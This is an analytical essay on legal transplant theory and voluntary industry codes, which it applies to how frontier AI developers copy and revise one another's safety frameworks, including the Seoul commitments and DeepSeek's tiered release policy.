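*On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, by the labour lawyer Kahn-Freund (1974), gives an early version of this idea. He started from Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that one nation's laws would suit another only by a great coincidence, because laws depend on climate, religion, wealth, customs and the form of government. Kahn-Freund thought most of these obstacles had shrunk because people in industrial countries lived in similar flats, did similar jobs and had similar accidents, and so needed similar law on housing, employment and injuries.

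But political differences had grown. Some countries were communist and others capitalist, some had presidents and others parliamentary governments, and unions, employers and churches had more influence in some than in others. A reformer who wants to borrow a rule should therefore worry less about how deep its roots go than about "who has planted the roots and who cultivates the garden".

England took even details of its 1969 divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand, although family law seems hard to borrow because it is so close to religion and custom. Ireland is similar to England in many ways but kept a constitutional ban on divorce. Kahn-Freund could explain this only by the political power of the Catholic hierarchy, though Irish voters may have agreed with their bishops.

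He thinks court procedure is harder to transplant because it determines who makes decisions. Nineteenth-century liberals brought the English jury to France and Germany, where the legal profession hated it. Germany replaced it in 1924 with panels of judges and lay people who decided cases together, and hardly anyone objected.

In labour law, Britain borrowed protection against unfair dismissal from Germany fairly easily, although it weakened the remedy. British tribunals could only award compensation, while German courts could order an employer to take the worker back. Rules on strikes and collective bargaining are harder to borrow because they affect the balance of power between unions and employers.

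Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 followed American law in treating collective agreements as contracts. American unions and employers usually negotiated a formal document for a single plant, in language that a court could interpret. British unions and employers bargained continuously and relied heavily on unwritten custom. The act also borrowed union registration from Australia, where a union had to register to take full part in the arbitration system. Britain rejected compulsory arbitration, so its unions had much less reason to register. Parliament repealed the act in 1974. The repeal is weak evidence for the theory, because the government had changed and Kahn-Freund was writing after the act had run into trouble.

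Kahn-Freund also admits exceptions. The French model of a separate court for complaints against the state spread across much of continental Europe, even though such a court redistributes power. He says this can happen under favourable conditions but doesn't specify them in advance. His argument is therefore more useful for ranking rules by how easily they should transfer than for predicting what will happen to any one of them.

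### A study of 49 countries

Whereas Kahn-Freund compared kinds of rule, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared recipients in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. They were responding to the economist Rafael La Porta and his colleagues, who had found that common-law countries gave investors the strongest legal protection. Some economists concluded from this finding that poor countries should adopt the common law. Berkowitz and colleagues argued that how a country received its law mattered more than which law it received.

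Their explanation starts with the people who are supposed to use the law. Even a ban on stealing needs interpretation, such as whether it covers a villager who grazes too many animals on common land. If a borrowed law suits local conditions, or people already know its basic principles, they will bring disputes to court and want the state to spend money on enforcement. Judges and lawyers can then improve the law as they handle cases. Otherwise, people arrange their affairs without it. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses, and even real corporations raised most of their money through relatives. The resulting weakness in legal institutions, called the transplant effect, can last for generations because courts that few people trust or use face little demand to improve.

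To test the idea, the researchers sorted the 49 countries in La Porta's data into three groups:

- **Origins** developed their formal legal systems largely by themselves. There are ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States.
- **Receptive transplants** received their law from abroad but either adapted it to local conditions or had a population already familiar with its principles. There are eleven.
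- **Unreceptive transplants** did neither. There are 28.

Adaptation requires an informed choice but not necessarily many changes. Colombia voluntarily copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 and altered a few provisions, but this doesn't count as adaptation because it apparently didn't understand how the changes would affect business. Familiarity requires a shared legal history that still affects legal practice. Australia is a clear case because British settlers brought English law with them, but a distant common origin in Roman law is not enough.

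Japan and Turkey show how the scoring works. Between 1868 and 1899, Japanese drafters first worked mainly from French models, then chose German law as the main basis for their civil code and left room for local custom. Japan scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for familiarity, and it counts as receptive because a country needs only one 1. Turkey took law from France in the nineteenth century and from Switzerland in the 1920s. It scores 0 on both measures, so it counts as unreceptive.

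They then needed a measure of how well each country's legal institutions worked, which they called legality. They combined five ratings from surveys covering 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken government contracts

The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between countries. This sum captured 84.6 per cent of it. Scores ranged from 8.51 to 21.91, with a standard deviation of 4.32.

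Finally, the researchers ran a regression to estimate how legality varied with the type of reception, the legal family and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They removed variables with little statistical support one at a time, which left:

Legality = 16.73 − 3.02 (if unreceptive) − 2.06 (if in the French family) + 4.27 (if in the OECD)

The standard errors are 0.96, 0.68 and 0.93, and the equation accounts for 74 per cent of the variation in legality. An unreceptive transplant scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower than a comparable country in the other two groups. The equation has no separate term for receptive transplants because their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the origin countries.

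Japan and Turkey are both OECD members. The equation predicts a legality of 21.0 for Japan, which is in the German family, and 15.9 for Turkey, which La Porta's data place in the French family. About three of the five points between them come from Turkey being coded as unreceptive.

The study found no direct effect of unreceptive transplantation on income, but a substantial indirect one through legality. Each point of legality was associated with an increase of 0.329 in the logarithm of national income per person, so a loss of 3.02 points corresponds to an income about 63 per cent lower. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that Colombia's income per person in 1994 would have been about $3,785 instead of $1,400 if it had received its law well. That is a lot to infer from 49 countries, and the estimate depends on the assumption that poor reception caused the weak institutions.

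### The director's duty of loyalty in Japan

Giving a whole country a single classification can also hide differences in how its imported rules fared. Japan is classified as receptive, but one of its best-known legal imports went almost unused for decades.

In 1950, Japan reformed its company law on the model of a 1933 Illinois act. The reform introduced a duty of loyalty, which in American law bars directors from putting their own interests ahead of the company's. Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt (2003), in *Re-Examining Legal Transplants*, found that Japanese courts did not apply it as a separate duty for almost forty years, after which it began to matter in cases.

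One reason for the delay was that Japan already had rules for much of the same conduct. Directors owed a duty of care and needed permission to do business with their own company, from the statutory auditor before the reform and from the board afterwards. *Shaping and Re-shaping the Duty of Loyalty in Japanese Law* (Taoka, 2019) notes that in 1970 the Supreme Court treated the loyalty clause as a mere restatement of the duty of care. The case concerned a political donation and involved no conflict of interest, so lawyers still debate how much weight the remark deserves.

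Kanda and Milhaupt explain the duty's history by how well it fitted its surroundings. They distinguish micro-fit, how well an imported rule complements the existing law, from macro-fit, how well it complements the country's economic and political institutions. For decades the duty added little, since older rules covered the most obvious conflicts and shareholders rarely sued directors. Courts began to use it, with its text hardly changed, as such lawsuits became more common and disputes arose that the older rules didn't cover.

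Japan became ready for the duty of loyalty long after adopting it, and a researcher who had checked in 1980 would probably have recorded a failure. Reform of directors' pay there has also been slow, and *Long Legal Transplants* (McGinty 2022) describes it as a transplant that has taken twenty years. The study of 49 countries doesn't capture such later changes, because it treats a country's reception as fixed when its modern legal system was formed, usually in the nineteenth century.

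It is less clear that the courts ended up applying the American duty. In 2008 the Supreme Court found that directors who had carelessly financed another business had breached their duties of both loyalty and care, even though they had no conflict of interest. Taoka calls the duty "notoriously vague". A rule can evidently come into use without keeping the meaning it had in the donor country, as Legrand would expect.

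### Objections to the transplant effect

The codes in the 49-country study depend on judgement. Another researcher might reasonably have given Turkey a 1 for adaptation, because of the draftsman's Swiss training and the nuances of the translation. India is harder to code. Halpérin (2014), in *Transplants of European Normativity in India and in Japan*, concludes that the two countries received Western law in very similar ways, although Britain ruled India and Japan stayed independent, but Berkowitz and colleagues put them in opposite groups. Anyone assigning such codes also knows roughly which countries have good courts today, and may find adaptation more readily there.

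The researchers tried to answer this objection by changing some of the disputed classifications. When they treated Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, the penalty for unreceptive transplants grew slightly, from 3.02 to 3.47. They also moved the United States, Finland and Norway from the origin group to the receptive transplant group, and the main estimates did not change. The first check is reassuring, but the second is less so because the two groups already had similar scores. Neither check reclassified Turkey or India.

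Another objection, which Bakardjieva Engelbrekt makes in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, is that the legal families are ideal types, simplified models that no real country matches. Most legal systems draw on several traditions. Israel, for instance, inherited Ottoman codes based on French models and then absorbed English principles under British rule. She also doubts that numerical scores can capture how law works, particularly when researchers take them from think tanks and interest groups.

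She mainly criticizes La Porta's work and finds the transplant effect more convincing. Her criticism also applies in part to Berkowitz and colleagues, who used the same legal families and survey ratings, but their main result depends less on the families than his did. When they used different ratings, for 1997 and 1998, the penalty for unreceptive transplants rose to 0.87 standard deviations, while the penalty for the French family fell from 0.48 to 0.35 and became statistically weaker.

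"Receptive" is an ideal type as well, and this is probably the bigger problem. Each country gets one classification for its whole legal system, but Kahn-Freund expected different rules to fare differently in the same country. He noted that Japan's family code had largely failed to shape family life before the First World War, even though Japan had adapted it with particular care. The legality score is just as broad, since it measures corruption and the safety of property in general, not whether anyone used a particular borrowed rule.

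The most serious objection is that colonial history could explain much of the result. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as familiar with English law because European settlers took over the land and brought their law. The settlers also brought money, schooling and political connections. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had argued that differences in early European settlement explain why some former colonies have better institutions. Berkowitz and colleagues contrast that theory with their own emphasis on local demand, but they didn't include settlement in their regression, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

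Taiwan was a Japanese colony from 1895 to 1945 and received the same codes that Japan had adapted for itself. The study counts it as unreceptive. In La Porta's data, judicial efficiency is 6.75 for Taiwan and 10 for Japan. This fits the theory's prediction that the same codes work less well when a foreign ruler imposes them, but fifty years of colonial rule could have weakened Taiwan's courts in other ways.

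OECD membership causes a similar problem. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members (Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey), and only three of the other 21 countries were not (Argentina, Chile and Israel). The estimated penalty therefore depends heavily on these seven countries. The researchers suggest that poor reception may have kept countries out of the OECD. If so, their estimate is too low, but the data can't rule out that a third factor caused both poor reception and non-membership.

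The study is good evidence that well-prepared recipients tend to have better legal institutions, but much weaker evidence that preparation is the cause. The Japanese case makes a causal link more plausible, because one country's use of a rule changed while the rule's text stayed much the same.

### The prediction for AI companies

If this view applies to AI companies, a copied safety framework should work best at a company that adapted it to its own products, has staff who already know the practice, and wanted it before outsiders asked for it. The first two conditions come directly from the study's coding, and the third comes from its idea of demand, which the researchers never measured. *Legal Origin Theory and the transplant effect* (2018), a textbook chapter, also links a transplant's success to the motives behind it. Wanting a rule is not enough, since Colombia chose its Spanish code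 freely. But a company that wants a framework mainly to look responsible has little reason to do more than publish it.

Suppose that Larch copies a framework a month before a summit and has no staff who have tested a model for biological risks. Alder copies the same text after two years of running such tests and once delaying a model because of the results. Both then get an ambiguous result. Alder's staff know which laboratory study would settle the question and have a budget for it. Larch has to find a contractor, who needs three months, and its managers release Heron in the meantime because the evidence doesn't clearly rule it out.

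Adaptation needs a careful definition, because a company could delete its halting provision and call that an adaptation. The study's standard of an informed choice helps define it. If Larch lets anyone download Heron, for example, a promise to monitor customers is unworkable. Larch could replace it with a test, before release, of whether outsiders can easily train away Heron's refusals. This would preserve the promise's protective function, which would be lost if Larch simply deleted the promise.

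Kahn-Freund's argument also implies that test procedures and report formats should transfer well, even to companies with little preparation. Clauses that let safety staff or outsiders stop a launch should transfer worst, because they take power from executives. A company can easily copy an advisory group whose recommendations its leaders may reject, but would find it harder to copy a group that can veto a launch.

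Researchers testing the main prediction should score each company's preparation before looking at its later conduct. They could compare the text of its framework with the donor's, check whether its safety staff had done similar work before, and look for tests or delays that predate its public promises. The prediction would fail if, among companies with similarly dangerous models, the unprepared ones delayed releases and paid for safeguards as often as the prepared ones.

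Money could mislead researchers here, much as OECD membership might in the study of countries. The richest developers can afford both experienced staff and expensive safeguards, and a dozen or so frameworks are too few for a regression to separate the effect of experience from that of money. Researchers would learn more by following one company before and after it hires experienced testers, while its framework stays the same. They should also count only occasions when a clause could have applied. Suitable cases for Japan's duty of loyalty took almost forty years to arise, and a halting provision may be unused only because no model has yet been dangerous enough to trigger it.

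## The view that companies copy rules to look legitimate

A well-prepared company may still copy a safety framework mainly because it wants governments, customers and its own staff to trust it. Some researchers think this motive is common and affects what companies do after copying. If publishing the framework is enough to win trust, managers have little reason to pay for the measures it describes.

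### Four motives for copying

Jonathan Miller, a law professor who studied Argentina's use of foreign legal models, sorted legal transplants by motive. In a cost-saving transplant, lawmakers copy a rule because that takes less work than developing their own. In an externally dictated transplant, a foreign government, lender or trading partner makes the rule a condition of its cooperation. In an entrepreneurial transplant, people who stand to gain from the rule promote it, such as lawyers trained in the foreign system whose skills will be in demand if their country adopts it. In a legitimacy-generating transplant, lawmakers choose a model for its prestige, because people may accept a rule from an admired source more readily than a domestic one.

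Larch could have had any of these motives for copying OpenAI's framework. Its two policy staff may have had only a month to write a framework, or a large customer may have refused to sign a contract without one. Its new head of safety may have helped write the original and wanted other companies to adopt it. Or its chief executive may have been about to attend a summit where ministers would recognise the wording.

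The motives for copying often overlap, and some leave the recipient more choice than others. *Malicious legal transplants* (Siems, 2018) describes a range from outright imposition, through international commitments, outside pressure and prestige, to voluntary adoption. How much a company has to do also depends on who is pressuring it. A large customer can demand test results before signing a contract, but the general public usually sees only the published policy.

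Rules copied to gain legitimacy can have more force than local ones might have had. Argentina's constitution of 1853 was largely a copy of the American one, and Miller argues that it lasted for seven decades because it was a copy. Argentines credited the American text with an almost miraculous power to solve problems, which he calls "talismanic" authority.

### Why organisations come to look alike

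In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow similar, even when the similarity doesn't make them more efficient. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that control money or contracts. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works tend to imitate an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals who have had the same training, belong to the same networks and take the same ideas from one employer to the next.

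John Meyer and Brian Rowan had explained in 1977 why the resemblance may be superficial. Organisations need support from outsiders, who expect to see certain departments, procedures and policies. Those procedures may get in the way of the work or conflict with each other. An organisation can refuse to adopt them and lose support, or follow them and work less well. It can also adopt them officially and let staff carry on much as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Schools, a standard example, check teachers' certificates carefully but seldom inspect their teaching.

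Decoupling can last a long time without anyone lying. Managers keep the official goals vague, inspect little and assume their colleagues are acting in good faith. At Larch, the executives may sincerely believe that the safety team is applying the framework, while the safety team believes the executives would delay a launch at its request, and both beliefs go untested if nobody ever asks.

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study governments in poor countries, apply this idea to states. They call the result isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous ones. Foreign donors can easily see whether a government has passed a model budget law, but not whether its budget office works. A government can therefore get more support by passing the law than by slowly improving the office. The law may also make improvement less likely, because the reform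 appears to have already happened.

Berkowitz and colleagues attribute the transplant effect to a lack of local demand for the law, whereas Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock emphasise that outsiders reward appearances. If those rewards are the main problem, even an experienced company may do little with its framework as long as outsiders can't tell whether it is being used.

### Stewardship codes

The spread of stewardship codes is good evidence that a rule can be widely adopted in places that don't have the problem it was written to solve. After the 2008 financial crisis, British officials concluded that pension funds, insurers and other institutional investors had failed to supervise the companies they owned. In 2010 Britain issued a voluntary code with seven principles. It asked these investors to monitor companies, vote, publish their policies and, when a company ignored their concerns,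 escalate the matter or act together.

The British plan assumed that institutional investors collectively hold most of the shares in listed companies. *The False Hope of Stewardship in the Context of Controlling Shareholders* (Puchniak 2021) shows that this is true in Britain and the United States but almost nowhere else. Institutional investors hold on average 6 per cent of the shares in Singapore's listed companies and 12 per cent in Hong Kong's. In both places, the three largest owners control a majority of the shares in at least 70 per cent of listed companies. These owners are typically families, other companies or the state, and they already supervise managers closely. The more likely danger is that they will abuse their power over smaller shareholders, which the British code doesn't address.

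Nineteen other jurisdictions issued codes anyway. Puchniak compared the latest versions of the 22 codes for institutional investors outside Britain and found that they contained an average of 6.68 of the seven British principles, with 18 containing all seven. Several countries later added principles they had left out, and none removed any.

He thinks Singapore and Hong Kong were engaged in "halo signalling", his term for adopting an admired rule to attract foreign investors without changing how companies are run. The stated justification for Singapore's code is a trend towards "fragmented ownership", though ownership there had become more concentrated. Private investor associations had a different reason to copy the British code, which was that issuing a respected code themselves could discourage their governments from imposing one.

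These are inferences about motive, and Puchniak admits that ranking a government's reasons is "more of an art than a science". Japan is a clear exception to halo signalling. Its government used the code to push cautious companies towards higher profits, although the British drafters had wanted to restrain excessive risk-taking. Singapore seems to have used stewardship to protect family and state control. Much the same text served very different purposes, which roughly fits Legrand's theory of changing meanings.

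To measure copied wording, Katelouzou and Siems (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Stewardship Codes*, ran 41 codes from 1991 to 2019 through plagiarism-detection software that looked for identical strings of at least four words. Malaysia's 2014 code shared 501 words with the 2012 British code, about 17 per cent of each document. Britain was the source in five of the ten most similar pairs of codes from different issuers. Few codes acknowledged such borrowing.

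Short strings can match by accident, so they repeated the test with strings of at least six words. The overlap between Britain and Malaysia fell to 343 words, which still suggests substantial copying. The overlap between Korea and Japan fell from 261 words to 36, so most of that overlap came from short phrases that drafters might have chosen independently.

Companies that write their own documents also end up with similar ones. Lori Holder-Webb and Jeffrey Cohen compared the ethics codes of 75 American firms and found that the codes shared much of their content and language. But regulators and stock exchanges had pressed companies to have such codes after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, so some of the similarity may come from shared legal requirements rather than a search for prestige.

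### What happened to the demanding principles

If companies and governments copy for appearances, they should most want to avoid the principles that require confrontation. Katelouzou and Siems found some support for this. They counted words that stood for each British principle, such as any word beginning with "escal" for escalation. Seventeen of the 41 codes never mentioned escalation and eighteen never mentioned collective action, but all mentioned voting. Japan's codes tended to use the gentler language of "constructive engagement".

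Puchniak objects that this method exaggerates the omissions, because a translated code may express the same idea in other words. He read the codes himself and confirmed that escalation and collective action are the principles most often missing, but found that only a few codes omit them. Leaving out collective action could also be a sensible adaptation, because where investors hold 6 per cent of a company, they have little influence even if they act together.

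The small number of omissions is a problem for the theory. An organisation that cares only about appearances might keep a demanding principle and ignore it, because a principle nobody has to follow is no burden. It has more reason to delete or soften a promise that outsiders could catch it breaking. Whether an organisation drops a demanding clause should therefore depend on how easily outsiders can check compliance, as well as on how demanding the clause is.

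### Did the codes change how investors voted?

Kenya's code had no signatories more than two years after its publication. In 2018 a review for the British government found the original British code "not effective in practice" and suggested considering its abolition if it continued to produce only boilerplate reports. The codes' weak results abroad therefore can't all be due to copying. A voluntary code may do little in any country if ignoring it has few consequences.

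Trang Nguyen and Charles Wang studied nine jurisdictions that adopted stewardship codes between 2014 and 2017. They report in *The Global Influence of Stewardship Codes on Shareholder Voting and Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that overall voting patterns did not change significantly. Shareholders did become more likely to oppose management in contested votes at companies that had few American institutional investors, but mainly because American investors bought shares in more companies in these jurisdictions and brought their voting habits with them. The codes seem to have advertised the jurisdictions to investors, which fits halo signalling, though this had a real effect on some companies.

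The evidence from Japan is more encouraging. *The Impact of Japan's Stewardship Code on Shareholder Voting* finds that the code changed how some Japanese institutions voted. Insurers that had accepted the code changed their voting whether or not they lent money to the company. Trust banks, which combine banking with managing other people's assets, changed theirs if they had accepted the code and had no loans to the company. A bank that lends to a company may hesitate to offend its managers, so a voluntary code probably works better where following it doesn't endanger other business.

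### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The most direct test of decoupling comes from American chemical companies, because pollution is easier to measure than good stewardship. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries like this one, which the public considers dangerous, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

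The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what companies had to organise but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress once a year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

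King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit. They scored each facility against this estimate, counting higher emissions as poor performance. They then averaged the scores for each firm and measured how the averages changed from year to year.

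Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same line of business. Heavier polluters had more to gain from the protection of membership, since outsiders who see only the shared code can't easily tell clean members from dirty ones.

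Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the main comparison, which controlled for size, visibility and starting emissions, their relative performance improved by 0.045 points a year less, with a standard error of 0.014. That is about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. A second model, which compared each firm with itself over time, gave an estimate of 0.070 points less, but with a standard error of 0.040, so the difference could have been due to chance. This model depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Together, these are fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that membership slowed it.

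The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly half. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, a voluntary code can change an industry without changing the companies that sign it, and comparing members with non-members would underestimate its benefits.

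Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start, or they may already have made the cheapest cuts. The models also explain little of the variation between firms, partly because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. The study covers only emissions, so it could have missed improvements in transport or emergency planning.

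Even so, the study avoids a problem that affects most research on copied rules. All the members had the same text, so differences in wording can't explain why the programme failed to produce faster improvement. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) attributes the weaknesses of such programmes to incentives, discussing bad performers who join to hide their record, members who make no effort, and firms that benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) also found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems in Australia.

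### How far findings about countries apply to companies

*Why Legal Transplants?*, a review of legal transplant research, criticises the field for paying too little attention to power and calls for more measurement. The studies of voluntary codes help address both gaps and suggest which findings about countries apply to companies.

Findings about the text of copied rules apply well to AI companies. Watson claimed that lawmakers copy prestigious sources even when the rules fit badly, and this is true of stewardship codes. The codes also reached 19 jurisdictions in about a decade, faster than company law spread, which makes rapid copying between companies more plausible. But the size of the transplant effect in the study of 49 countries can't usefully be applied to companies, because that study measured courts, corruption and the security of property.

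An unused clause in a company's voluntary framework is less likely to come into use later, because outsiders usually can't ask a court to apply it. Japan's duty of loyalty, by contrast, eventually came into use partly because shareholders began to sue. A company that misleads the public about its conduct may still face other legal claims, but an unused halting provision depends more on someone inside the company being willing to invoke it.

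Companies can also revise their policies quickly, which can hide decoupling from outsiders. A government that ignores a law often leaves it in force, since repeal takes time and attracts attention. If Larch finds a promise inconvenient, a few executives can approve a weaker version. Someone who then compares Larch's policy with its conduct will see that they match but miss that Larch lowered the standard to meet the conduct. Researchers therefore also need to compare successive versions of the policy.

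Direct competition makes compliance more expensive. Countries compete for investment, but Singapore wouldn't lose its economy to Hong Kong by taking stewardship seriously. If Larch delays Heron for two months, a competitor may win customers who never come back. Competitors may also struggle to discipline one another. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties an industry association can impose on its members. But a competitor has a good reason to publicise Larch's failures.

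A company is less likely to copy another's safety framework only for show if it also hires that company's safety staff. Those staff know how to run the tests and why the drafters chose a particular threshold, which no published framework fully explains. Countries that copy a law can train their lawyers abroad, but they seldom recruit the officials who administered the original. New staff may also bring their old employer's shortcuts.

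Symbolic adoption is probably a greater risk for companies than for countries. Experienced staff can make a framework workable, but they can't make executives accept a delay. Symbolic adoption may also be harder to detect than it was in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American law required factories to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

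### How a symbolic commitment can become real

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that a promise made for show may still come to constrain the company. Suppose Larch appoints a head of safety only so that its press release can name one. She takes the job seriously, hires two testers and asks at a launch meeting why Heron has a release date but no Safeguards Report. The executives can overrule her, but only by breaking a published promise in front of witnesses. If a journalist or a large customer later asks for the same report, overruling her becomes harder.

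Responsible Care developed partly in this way. Its public commitment gave critics something to measure the industry against. By the late 1990s, industry leaders were publicly admitting that the programme's results had disappointed them, and it was moving towards third-party checks. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

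But King also concludes that successful programmes usually rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the better ones often have third parties check compliance. So his account supports only a modest form of the reply, which is that symbolic commitments can become real, but often because someone adds the checks and consequences they originally lacked.

The American nuclear industry is a useful comparison. After the Three Mile Island accident, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a government regulator when a member resisted, and it did so twice. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator's backing may not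 fully explain the institute's success.

Some companies may need less pressure than others. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 chemical facilities in which Responsible Care most influenced firms that already had an environmental programme. That fits the view that a recipient's preparation matters, but 16 facilities are too few to settle the question.

### The prediction for AI companies

This view predicts that safety frameworks will spread quickly among companies that need the trust of governments or large customers, especially around summits and when regulation seems likely. Companies would keep the recognisable parts, such as the list of risks and the names of the thresholds, but drop or soften provisions that could prevent a launch. Their conduct would change little unless somebody could impose a sanction, such as a fine under a statute, a cancelled contract or an embarrassing public finding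 by an independent auditor.

The spread of frameworks is weak evidence for this view, because Watson's theory predicts it too. The two theories differ over what happens to burdensome clauses, such as a halting provision. Watson expects borrowed text to persist even when it fits badly, so the halting provision should survive with the rest. If companies copy to look legitimate, it should be among the first to weaken. For example, "Larch will not release Heron until the safeguards pass" might become "Larch will consider whether further safeguards are appropriate".

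The stewardship codes suggest that a promise's fate depends on how burdensome it is and how easily outsiders can check it. Companies will likely weaken burdensome promises soonest when outsiders can check them, as with a fixed testing deadline. Burdensome promises that are hard to check, such as giving safety "appropriate weight" in launch decisions, may stay in the text and have no effect. Promises that are easy to keep, such as publishing a summary of each revision, will likely survive, and companies will mostly keep them. Researchers should sort the provisions by burden and ease of checking before they look at the revisions.

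The theory would be hard to defend if burdensome, checkable provisions survived revision as often as provisions that are easy to meet. It would also be hard to defend if companies regularly delayed releases or bought expensive safeguards because of their frameworks when no outsider could have detected or punished a failure to do so. A company's private records would be the best evidence of this, since a company may announce a delay to the press in order to look legitimate.

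Comparing companies that have frameworks with companies that don't is less reliable. The developers with the most dangerous models may adopt frameworks first, just as the dirtier chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. Their record could then look worse even if the frameworks helped. A better comparison would follow the same company before and after it adopts a framework, and check whether developers without one changed their conduct over the same period.

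## How safety frameworks spread from company to company

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other developers had published one by March 2025. They may have copied each other or responded separately to the same governments and risks. The dates mostly support separate responses, but some details of the wording are hard to explain without copying.

### From one framework to twelve

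METR proposed this kind of safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both could have learned from Anthropic's policy, which was already public, but governments were also pressing them. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and recommended this kind of framework.

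At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East turned the request into a promise by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government, they agreed that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Companies without a framework were to publish one before the following summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists new signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

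Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American coding start-up, published their frameworks in the summer of 2024. Most of the others came out close to the deadline. A list that METR dates to 8 February 2025 includes Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the Emirati company G42 and xAI, whose framework was still a draft. Cohere's framework has the same month in its file name. By March, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

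Nine months later, METR counted the same twelve companies. If companies had mainly been imitating admired competitors, a few more would probably have adopted frameworks during those months. The sudden stop suggests that the deadline caused much of the adoption.

Frameworks stopped spreading even though some signatories had not kept their promise to publish one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated tracker, lists six without a framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Some of them may have published one since. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves twelve of the twenty signatories with a framework for severe risks.

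In 2026 the established developers mostly revised their existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February and two more versions in April, according to METR. A company that copied Anthropic's policy in March would have had an outdated version within weeks.

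### Chinese developers

The most important newcomer of 2026 was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had not signed the Seoul commitments. On 3 December it published a twelve-page summary of its risk policy. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a framework written for a company like OpenAI would fit it badly.

DeepSeek wrote its policy around this problem. It compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers:

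- **L1** models are weaker than the best downloadable model, and DeepSeek can release them under its standard procedures.
- **L2** models match or beat the best downloadable model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release them for download only with documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines.

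TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek assigns the tiers separately for each area, so a mediocre model that was very good at hacking would still face the stricter rules. DeepSeek also tests models without the filters it uses on its website, since people who download a model don't get them.

DeepSeek's policy has no obvious single donor. It refers to red-line categories from a framework by two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its four risk areas closely match the four that the European Union's code of practice singles out. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum under China's 2023 rules on ethics review. DeepSeek may therefore have combined a domestic template, a foreign code and a local legal requirement.

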